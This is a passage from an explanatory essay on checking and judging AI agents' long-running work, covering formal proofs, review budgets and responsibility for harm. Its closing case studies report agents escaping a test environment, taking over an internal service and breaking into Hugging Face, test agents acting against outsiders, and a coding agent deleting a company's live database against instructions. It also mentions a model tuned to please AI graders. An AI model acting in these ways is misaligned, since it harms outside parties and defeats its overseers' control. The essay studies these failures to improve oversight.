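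Someone has to read the theorem before this result can be trusted, though nobody has to read all 13 million lines. *AIProver* (2026) explains that Lean can certify that a proof is valid and complete, but a judge must decide whether the formal theorem says exactly what the original did, with no extra assumptions or missing conditions. Suppose someone formalising Fermat's theorem accidentally required n to be both even and odd. Lean would accept a very short proof, because no such number exists and there would be no cases to prove.

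Anthropic had a program confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. That statement is short and uses only familiar ideas, so a mathematician can check it in a minute. The Navier–Stokes statement is much harder to check because it depends on formal definitions of a fluid, a smooth force and a solution, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

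The assessor should also check which axioms a proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean to accept a tiny, bogus proof. Lean's logical definition of one text operation gave a different answer from the compiled program, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was sound, but the bogus proof needed an extra axiom that lets Lean accept the results of compiled programs. Lean's command for listing axioms revealed it. Anthropic's proof has no such axiom. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days.

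A valid Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proofs differ in this way. It also shows that no program can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean in every case. Lean's check still establishes OpenAI's formal theorem, but it doesn't confirm every step of the written proof.

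The written version matters because others build on it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI warned in accompanying notes that results without a formal proof might contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Two of them used a construction that a sign error had invalidated, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

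That makes 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but this isn't an error rate, since nobody could have checked the whole collection in a day. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if somebody had formalised the argument exactly as written. But an AI model translating the argument might have corrected the sign without mentioning it, and the Lean proof would then have passed while the manuscript stayed wrong. The case also suggests checking shared constructions first when results depend on each other, since doing so here would have exposed all three failures at once.

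Most agent work has no formal proof; nobody can write a theorem stating that a reminder system treats patients well. The clinic's manager still has much the same job as the mathematician who reads the formal statement of Fermat's theorem. A computer can confirm that 200 test patients received the expected message, but a person has to decide whether that message is the right one.

### An order for checking

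The assessor should start with checks that are cheap and could end the matter, and leave slow judgments for work that has survived them.

1. List what the brief required before opening the agent's report. A list taken from the agent's plan or its own checking program could repeat the "41/41" mistake.
2. Save the files and logs where the agent can't change them. Otherwise the evidence may change during the check.
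3. Use the logs to confirm that each required piece of work took place. If something important is missing, send the work back now.
4. Run the acceptance tests again on a clean copy, using the tests as they were before the run.
5. Look for decisions the agent made alone, such as leaving out data, changing a definition or giving up on a requirement.
6. Trace every number that the decision depends on to the run that produced it, then do the same for a random sample of the others.
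7. Try cases the agent hasn't seen. The manager could add ten made-up patients, including one who has opted out of reminders and one who shares a phone with a relative.
8. Have an AI checker, preferably from another developer, look for further errors. Investigate what it flags, and don't count silence as a pass.
9. Mark each important claim as confirmed, contradicted or unverified, and record who or what checked it.

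In step 6, checking 20 randomly chosen numbers gives an 88% chance of finding an error if one in ten is wrong (1 − 0.9²⁰), but only an 18% chance if one in 100 is, so the assessor must trace the most important numbers individually. The random sample should also come from the whole report. In *Into the Unknown*, the AI judge examined only a few numbers per paper and rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could certify only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely explanation is that Opus 5.5 documented its main results well and the rest poorly.

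An assessor can responsibly leave a check to a machine if a person has confirmed that it tests the right thing, that the agent can't interfere with it, and that its error rate is acceptable given the harm a missed failure could do. Running tests, comparing totals and checking formal proofs usually meet these conditions. A machine can also search for errors, as a source of leads. A person still has to decide what the brief required, whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and whether the agent had good reason to leave out 310 patients, although an AI model can help by collecting the evidence.

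The acceptable error rate depends on the claim. Of the 52 numbers that both of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' methods accepted, one was wrong, and with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as one in ten. The clinic could accept that rate for background figures in the agent's plan, but it shouldn't for the list of patients who have opted out of reminders, which the manager needs to compare with the original records.

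## Judging whether the work is useful

The clinic's manager has confirmed the agent's counts and tested its reminder system, but still has to decide whether to adopt the plan. A result is useful to the extent that it serves the people it should serve better than the best alternative would. Accurate and complete work can still fail to be useful if the clinic could have bought something just as good, or if the work benefits the wrong people.

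The agent's plan is to send reminders and to hold back some midday appointments until the day before for patients who depend on the bus, which the manager had agreed it could propose. To estimate the effect, the agent ran a back-test, applying the plan to last year's records. It calculated that 1,440 of the 4,800 missed appointments, or 30%, would have gone ahead.

That figure compares the plan with doing nothing. The clinic could also send reminders and leave the calendar alone, and the same back-test gives 1,200 for that:

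1,440 − 1,200 = 240

Holding back the midday slots therefore adds 240 kept appointments a year, or between four and five a week. Whether the agent also deserves credit for the 1,200 depends on whether the clinic could have bought a reminder service instead. If its software supplier already sells one, the clinic could have gained those appointments without a five-day run. If nobody sells one that works with the booking system, building it may be the most useful thing the agent did.

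The held slots also make other people wait. Suppose they push the other 32,000 appointments back by half a day on average. That is 16,000 days of waiting, or about 67 days for each of the 240 extra appointments that go ahead. This could be worthwhile if the extra appointments go mostly to people whose diabetes would otherwise go untreated and the other patients are coming for routine checks, but it may not be if many of those waiting are in pain. The agent can look up who is in each group, but the manager and the doctors have to decide how much waiting is acceptable, and they would do well to ask some patients.

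The back-test is less reliable than its exact figures make it look. Last year's records can't show how patients would have responded to reminders they never received, so the agent had to assume an effect. The figure of 240 also depends on a guess about how many patients would use the midday slots. If the true gain is half as large, each extra appointment comes with 133 days of waiting. A three-month trial would be too short to confirm the gain, because the slots should save about 60 appointments in that time, and missed appointments can easily differ by 40 from one quarter to the next by chance. The clinic could start the reminders now, since they bring most of the gain, and try the held slots with a few doctors for a year.

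### Work that passes its tests and still isn't ready

Software is a good place to see how much automatic tests leave out, because developers have long used them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared such tests with a full human review. METR gave an agent 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The projects' developers had already solved these issues and written tests for their solutions, which the agent couldn't see.

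The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found that all 15, including four that had passed, needed substantial extra work before the project could accept them. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One also got the main function wrong in a way that the developers' tests had missed.

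The work may still have been useful. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per attempt to repair the four that passed, and 42 minutes per attempt across all 15. The developers had taken about 78 minutes per issue, so an average attempt might have saved 36 minutes. Reading and understanding the agent's code would take up some of that time, though. In a separate trial that included the same projects, METR had found that experienced developers worked more slowly when they could use AI.

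The repair times are rough because METR's staff estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without asking the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the agent was simple. A larger follow-up in 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked maintainers, who would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The models in both studies are now out of date.

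Current models are far more capable, but the gap hasn't closed. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index fell short of the organization's standard for its employees.

A test covers what its writer thought to measure, but much of what makes work usable is so obvious to the people who do it that nobody writes it down. A maintainer, for example, expects documentation in the project's usual style. The clinic's receptionists will expect to see which patients got a reminder, and none of the 200 test cases covers that. The manager can find such gaps by asking a receptionist to use the system for an hour before deciding anything.

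### What a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard closer to usefulness. It tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good.

In October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

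This is probably the best single measure of how useful agents have become to people who buy finished work, and it shows very fast progress. But the evaluators can look at the professional's version of the project, which most assessors can't do. A client who gives the project to an agent instead of a professional has only the agent's version, and must judge whether it belongs to the successful 41% with nothing to compare it to.

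The index also treats a professional's work as the alternative, which isn't true for everyone. A charity that can't afford a designer might otherwise have no leaflet, so one well below professional standard could still help it, despite being a failure in the index. A company with its own design team might gain very little from a leaflet that is a success in the index.

### A million lines of code

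Long runs can produce so much that the amount itself looks like an achievement. In January 2026 the software company Cursor described several very long runs of its coding agents. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

Outsiders were sceptical at first because the project's automatic builds were failing and it came without instructions for building the browser. A few days later, after Cursor had added instructions, the programmer Simon Willison got the browser to run and was impressed. The pages it displayed had obvious glitches, but they were legible and looked mostly right.

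The browser adds almost nothing for users, who can already get several excellent browsers for free, but it may have been very useful as an experiment. Cursor wanted to know how many agents could work together on a large project. When all the agents had equal status, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress. The project would still have looked busy and healthy to anyone counting changes to the code. Cursor did better after it made some agents planners and others workers.

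Two of Cursor's other runs show the difference between how much code agents produce and how useful it is. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one software framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks, but Lin writes that it "still needs careful review". Assuming a developer can review 500 changed lines an hour, that would take 918 hours, or about 23 working weeks. The other run was the least spectacular of the three, but the only one with an obvious benefit to customers. An agent made video rendering 25 times faster in an unreleased product, and Cursor had already accepted the code and planned to release it soon.

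Measures of activity have the same weakness inside AI laboratories. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code its researchers write is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress. Popular AI points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that the number of agent-workdays does not show that research has become three times faster.

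To avoid being swayed by the volume of work, an assessor can ask what somebody will do differently because of it. With the video code, for example, customers will wait less. If nobody can name a decision or action that would change, the work probably isn't useful yet.

### Can someone delegate the judgment?

Assessors who are short of time may want another AI model to identify the results worth using. This is harder than looking for errors, because the model has to predict what the work would lead to, and then somebody has to decide how much that matters.

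In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and recruited experienced safety researchers to score them from one to five. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers had felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

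The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would have done so in 77%. On the 50 pairs where the same researcher had scored both proposals, the human figure was 83%.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A model that guessed would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and the study tested many models, so luck could explain even the best score. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reported that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The samples are too small to show that models have become worse judges, but these results give no sign that their judgment has improved along with their other abilities.

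The human result of 77% applies to pairs that the study chose because people saw a large difference. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and the filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%. On an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's opinion may not be much better than a model's. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than whether the experts were right. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

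Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, and did worse when both answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in those cases models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. An assessor choosing between two agents' plans for the same brief faces the same situation. A model that makes this mistake might prefer double-booking to telephone consultations, because double-booking answers "reduce missed appointments" more directly.

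### Signs that models' judgment is improving

Other evidence is more favourable to the models. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts design experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline by a factor of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent training methods to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, from AI models. The agents' best methods worked, and did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

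Researchers at OpenAI also credited Codex with insights about pretraining, according to The Rundown AI. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, which helps explain why one researcher doubted that the human edge in ideas would last. We can't tell from interviews how often the agents' ideas were good, since people remember the successes, but these researchers had little reason to exaggerate how replaceable they were.

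*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that the remaining weakness may be in choosing a concrete approach. It gave agents the published work of a research field up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people in the field published in 2026. The agents often arrived at the same problems and motivations as the human researchers, but much less often at the same approach.

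Experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. Compared with the papers, the AI proposals did worst on expected success, and those whose ideas no human paper shared did worst of all. A different approach could still be better, but these results make it less likely that the agents had seen opportunities that people had missed.

The studies' results are consistent if models judge well only when they can measure the outcome. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method, look at the score and try again, while the models in TASTE had only the text of the proposals. If this explanation is right, an assessor can get better judgments from a model by giving it something to measure, such as the back-test, than by asking which plan it prefers.

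### Using a model's opinion safely

Models' preferences can also depend on irrelevant details. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that AI judges' verdicts on pairs of AI-generated scientific hypotheses changed noticeably when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 questions about research and engineering choices, therefore asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and gave a model credit only if it was right both times. A model that always picks the first option scores zero under this rule, but could score 50% if each question were asked only once. Random guessing scores 25%. The clinic's manager can easily use the same method, and should ignore the model's choice if it changes when the order of the plans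 is reversed.

A more serious problem arises when the agent has learned to please AI judges. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. If it's accurate, a company that lets one model approve another's work could collect many highly rated results that nobody wants, and it couldn't tell this from the ratings.

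A model can reasonably do most of the work of judging usefulness. It can calculate how much the plan adds beyond reminders alone, list the groups who gain and lose, and argue against its own recommendation. It may predict patients' behaviour better than the manager can. But even perfect predictions wouldn't determine whether 240 kept appointments are worth 16,000 days of waiting. If the manager lets a model decide that, they have still made a choice about other people's care and have to be able to explain it to those people.

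### Two hours to read 45.6 hours of work

A person who remains responsible for judging whether the work is useful needs time to do so. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers now average 5.7 agent-workdays per person per day, up elevenfold. More than two thirds of them have at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

5.7 agent-workdays × 8 = 45.6 agent-hours

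Suppose a researcher needs five minutes to review what an agent does in an hour:

45.6 × 5 minutes = 228 minutes = 3.8 hours

That is nearly half of an eight-hour day. If the researcher has two hours, they can cover 24 agent-hours, and the other 21.6, or about 47%, go unread. The five minutes and the two hours are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the first of them:

| Review time per agent-hour | Time to review everything | Unread after two hours |
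|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.5 hours | None |
| 5 minutes | 3.8 hours | 47% |
| 10 minutes | 7.6 hours | 74% |
| 15 minutes | 11.4 hours | 82% |

At the mid-August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, reading for five minutes per agent-hour would have taken just over two hours, so a researcher with two hours could have read nearly everything. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest how quickly the reading can become unmanageable. If 21.6 agent-hours go unread each day, the backlog reaches nine hours of reading by the end of a five-day week.

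OpenAI expects that as agents take over more of the work, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit how fast everything else can go. If judging results is one of those tasks, running more agents mostly adds to the pile of unread work. A researcher who can review 24 agent-hours a day might get more from starting fewer runs and choosing them better. Asking for shorter reports also helps, as long as the agent doesn't leave out uncertainties to save space.

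### What to read first

Some of the 45.6 hours doesn't need reading. Agents spend a lot of time on searches that find nothing and attempts they later abandon. Reading is most valuable where a serious problem is likely, where it would cost a lot if nobody noticed, and where a person can find it quickly. An assessor can make a rough estimate:

**value of reading = chance of a serious problem × cost if nobody notices ÷ time to read**

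Here is how a researcher's 3.8 hours of reading might look, with invented numbers:

| Result | Chance of a serious problem | Cost if nobody notices | Time to read | Expected saving per hour of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to training code that the whole team uses | 5% | 200 hours | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Experiment that will decide next month's work | 20% | 80 hours | 1 hour | 16 hours |
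| Summary for colleagues | 30% | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Notes on ideas the team has dropped | 50% | None | 1.8 hours | None |

Reading the first three takes the full two hours, so the notes go unread. They are the most likely to contain mistakes, but leaving them unread does no harm. If the researcher starts with the notes because they arrived first, only 12 minutes remain for everything else. About half of the work goes unread in both cases, so you can't tell much about how well somebody is supervising their agents from the unread share alone.

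The calculation assumes that a reader will notice any serious problem, which is optimistic because people miss many hidden defects. It also requires knowing how each result will be used. The researcher can't rank an experiment properly without knowing that next month's work depends on it, and an agent sorting the results may not know that either. It therefore makes sense to decide before a run starts which results somebody will act on, and to reserve time to review them.

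The clinic's manager should first read the comparison between the full plan and reminders alone, then the estimate of how much longer other patients will wait. Unlike a forty-page history of missed appointments, even an accurate one, those two pages could change the manager's decision.

### When unread work goes to other people

The easiest way to deal with unread work is to send it to somebody else. If the researcher sends the half-hour summary to ten colleagues without reading it, and each of them spends half an hour on it, the team loses five hours to save one person 30 minutes. The sender may not notice the loss, because other people spend the time. This probably explains some of the complaints about "AI slop" among OpenAI's staff.

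The same thing can happen between organisations. OpenAI left much of the checking of its 722 mathematics manuscripts to mathematicians who hadn't asked for them. At two days per manuscript, which is optimistic for difficult work, checking the collection would take one specialist 1,444 working days, or more than six years. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI was still making corrections later in October, and that a surge in AI research could bring a similar burden elsewhere.

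There are good reasons to share unfinished work. OpenAI also published formal versions of many of the proofs, which makes checking much easier. A mathematician who has spent years on one of the problems may be glad to see a possible solution early. The recipient is also sometimes the better judge. For example, the clinic's manager could reasonably send the waiting-time estimate to a doctor who knows which patients can safely wait.

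This is fair because the recipient knows what they are getting and can refuse it. The manager might write, "I've checked the counts and read the comparison with reminders. I haven't read the appendix. Could you spend 20 minutes on page four?" The doctor can then plan the time or say no. If the manager instead sends the whole plan with "looks good to me", the doctor will reasonably assume that somebody has read it and may approve it without reading it, when the manager hasn't read it either.

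Unlike the doctor, patients never receive the plan, so they can't send it back, and those who wait longer for an appointment may not learn why. If the manager doesn't have time to read the page about waiting times, the clinic should leave the midday slots as they are and send only the reminders.

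## Tracing a bad outcome back to human decisions

Suppose the clinic adopts the agent's full plan, although nobody has read the page about waiting times. A few months later, a patient with an infected foot waits three days longer than she would have under the old calendar, and loses two toes. The manager never decided that she should wait. The doctors saw whoever was on their lists, the developer has never heard of the clinic, and the agent finished its work long ago. When she asks whose fault it was, each of them can plausibly say it wasn't theirs.

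### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in some cases they could all be right. The paper is about learning machines, whose behaviour depends on what they have picked up from data or experience as well as on what their makers wrote. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
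2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. They therefore lack the knowledge and control that blame requires.
4. Blaming the machine itself makes no sense.
5. So nobody deserves blame for what the machine does.

Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias thought this was "not a realistic option".

A lot depends on whether the operator has to predict the particular act or only the kind of harm. The clinic's manager couldn't have known that this patient would wait three extra days. But anyone who holds back appointments for some patients can predict that others will wait longer, and that some of those will be ill. We normally blame people for harm of a kind they could foresee, even if they couldn't foresee the victim or the day. The argument needs Step 2 to be true of both particular acts and kinds of harm,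 but it is much less convincing about kinds of harm.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow found a similar gap in "Killer Robots" (2007) by ruling out each party that might be held responsible. Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose a wrong target. The commander sent it into battle but didn't pick that target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. The machine picked the target, but it can't suffer, so punishing it achieves nothing. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

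This conclusion is stronger than Matthias's, and how reasonable it is depends on the stakes. Few people would say that a clinic may use an agent to write a leaflet only if somebody could be blamed for every possible error in it. That requirement is more reasonable for a run that could kill people.

### Blame for earlier choices

A drunk driver who can't brake in time still deserves blame for the crash, because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. We can likewise trace an AI agent's act back to the person who chose its goal, granted it access or decided that nobody needed to watch it. That person deserves blame only if, when making that choice, they had knowledge and control and could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm that followed.

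Tracing has limits because people often can't tell, when they make a choice, where it will lead years later, as Manuel Vargas pointed out in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005). With agents the delay is usually shorter, but the chain of decisions can include more people. An engineer who wrote a settings file in January may have had no idea that somebody would use it for a five-day run in June.

In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked how people could design a system so that somebody can fairly answer for what it does. They proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both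 what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

The clinic's new calendar fails the first condition if it delays treatment for an infected foot as readily as a routine check. It fails the second if the manager doesn't understand how the held slots affect other patients. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a well-designed system could meet both while running overnight. A manager could also click "approve" 6,000 times without having meaningful control. It is hard to know how responsive a system has to be, because a general-purpose agent may respond properly to a hundred moral reasons in testing and fail to respond to the next one.

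In "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018), Sven Nyholm argued that writers on the responsibility gap had wrongly pictured machines as acting alone. A self-driving car or a military robot works with people who set its goals, supervise it and can stop or change it. In his view, those people are like a manager or a commanding officer, who can be responsible for what subordinates do without choosing each act.

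This describes a days-long run quite well. But a human manager can usually follow what a subordinate is doing, and the evidence on supervision suggests that people often can't follow what an agent is doing. If so, the supervisor may not deserve blame for missing a particular error, though somebody may still deserve blame for choosing a method of supervision that nobody could carry out.

Daniel Tigard argued in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that the gap does not exist. On his view, holding someone responsible can include demanding reasons and imposing sanctions as well as blaming, and the practice is flexible enough to cover new technology. The patient could be owed an explanation, treatment and a change to the calendar even if no one deserved blame.

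A defender of Matthias could accept all of this and reply that there is still no one to blame, so the disagreement is partly about what "responsibility" should mean. But Tigard is right on the practical point that an organisation can't use the lack of a culprit as a reason not to explain or repair anything.

### Many hands and the nearest human

It can also be hard to tell who is to blame for harm when no learning machine is involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly argues that the more complex a technological system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible when something goes wrong.

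Small lapses can add up to a large risk. Suppose five people in turn check a change to a computer system, and each misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the fault gets past all five about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). If each person takes less care because there are four other checks, and misses the fault 50% of the time, it gets through once in 32 times (0.5⁵). The risk is then almost 100 times as high, although each person is only two and a half times as likely to miss the fault.

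Madeleine Clare Elish described a different mistake in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

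The clinic's deputy could be blamed in this way. If the manager hands over an off-switch at 8 p.m. without a note about what to look for, and the agent does harm at 3 a.m., an inquiry may find that the deputy "was in charge". An organisation can make both mistakes in one inquiry if it decides that responsibility for the plan was too widely shared to blame anyone senior, and then disciplines the deputy.

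### PocketOS and its lost database

Three incidents from 2026 show how far people can trace harm from real agents back to human decisions. PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April, a coding agent working on a routine task in the company's test system deleted its live database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers were arriving to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

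The agent was Cursor's and ran an Anthropic model, and a company called Railway hosted the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Human decision | Who made it | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Store an access key that could delete live data where the agent could use it | PocketOS | Crane didn't know the key was so powerful. PocketOS could probably have found out. |
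| Rely on backups that Railway kept with the data | PocketOS | Railway's documentation warned that deleting the storage deletes its backups. |
| Let software delete data immediately, with no way to undo it | Railway | Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, so it knew that people delete things by mistake. |
| Make the broadest key the easiest one to create | Railway | Customers would tend to create keys with more access than they needed. |
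| Use written rules to keep the agent from destructive actions | Cursor and PocketOS | Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agents ignored instructions. |

The two accounts conflict about the key. Crane writes that all of Railway's keys had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to pick. Both have a commercial reason to blame the other side, and Cursor's account might change our understanding of what happened.

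Even so, there is hardly a responsibility gap here. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would delete the data on that Friday, but a tired employee with the same key could have done it too. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, which it describes as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent", and runaway scripts were a problem long before agents existed.

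Railway probably deserves the most blame for the missing delay, because it had already solved the same problem in its dashboard. PocketOS deserves some for keeping no recent copy elsewhere, since other businesses depended on its records. It deserves more if anyone there had heard of the earlier Cursor failures that Crane lists. Railway later recovered the data, which greatly reduced the harm but doesn't make the earlier decisions more careful.

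### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published a technical report with the dates of many human decisions.

| When | Human decision | Who made it | What they knew or could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
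| Before the tests | Set 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved | OpenAI | The people who built the test suspected that some tasks were impossible. |
| Before the tests | Leave out safeguards and monitoring used elsewhere in the company | OpenAI | The tests were meant to bring out dangerous abilities. |
| Late May | Let agents carry on after seeing them exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw the activity | The team had seen agents get past their limits. |
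| 27 June | Advise that the run needn't stop after a security alert | On-call response staff | They had traced the alert to agents in the hacking tests. |
| 5–7 July | Repair a service that agents had taken over, then restart the tests | OpenAI | Agents had gained an administrator's powers, but the leaders handling the response didn't grasp the significance of the messages. |

By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

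The unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages, so an unsolved task was over 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. That doesn't prove that all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the test's makers hadn't intended any task to be impossible, and that it isn't always easy to tell whether one is. But Fortune (2026) reports that the makers had raised the possibility. OpenAI had good reason to include very hard tasks, since it wanted to find the limits of its models. It could also have given the agents an acceptable way to report that they had found no solution.

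The failure to connect the warnings is harder to excuse. One team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in May, and in June the on-call staff linked suspicious activity to the same kind of messages. OpenAI as a company had the information it needed, but these facts were not apparent to the leaders deciding how to respond to the July compromise. This is the problem of many hands applied to knowledge, and organisations can do something about it.

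In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have" instead. The second wording seems the better description because it admits that OpenAI fell short of a standard, while the first states only what was possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

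The on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June probably deserve less of the blame than the leaders who could have written a rule in the spring about when to pause a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting one, which suggests that the old rules weren't clear enough. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without such a rule, someone on call has to weigh a vague suspicion against the certainty of interrupting colleagues' research.

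The restart on 7 July needs the most explanation. Two days earlier, staff had found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor of engineering, thinks OpenAI relied on a judgment made at the start of the test (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). He thinks people should reconsider whether a task should continue each time an agent gains a new capability. OpenAI did stop and make repairs, but it restarted without knowing how far the problem went. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

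All of this depends on OpenAI's own account of what its staff decided. METR's review covered how the agents behaved but not how OpenAI responded.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents attempting one of its simulated hacking challenges took harmful action against real people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm.

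| Human decision | Who made it | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents open internet access | AISI | Agents could reach outsiders. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and was slow to reconsider it. |
| Switch off the developers' filters against hacking | AISI, as a trusted tester | Agents would attempt things the filters normally block. |
| Rely on general security monitoring | AISI | It might notice harm only afterwards. |
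| Use faulty instructions in some runs, which implied that no permitted solution existed | AISI, by mistake | A check of the instructions could have found the fault. |
| Give no specific instruction against deceiving people | AISI | Staff had thought that a model's training made this unnecessary. |

AISI writes that it didn't anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity, which was reasonable in early July. But on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, four days before AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July. Although that was little time to learn from another organisation's accident, especially without the full report, it was long enough to pause a test with open internet access and ask whether the same thing could happen.

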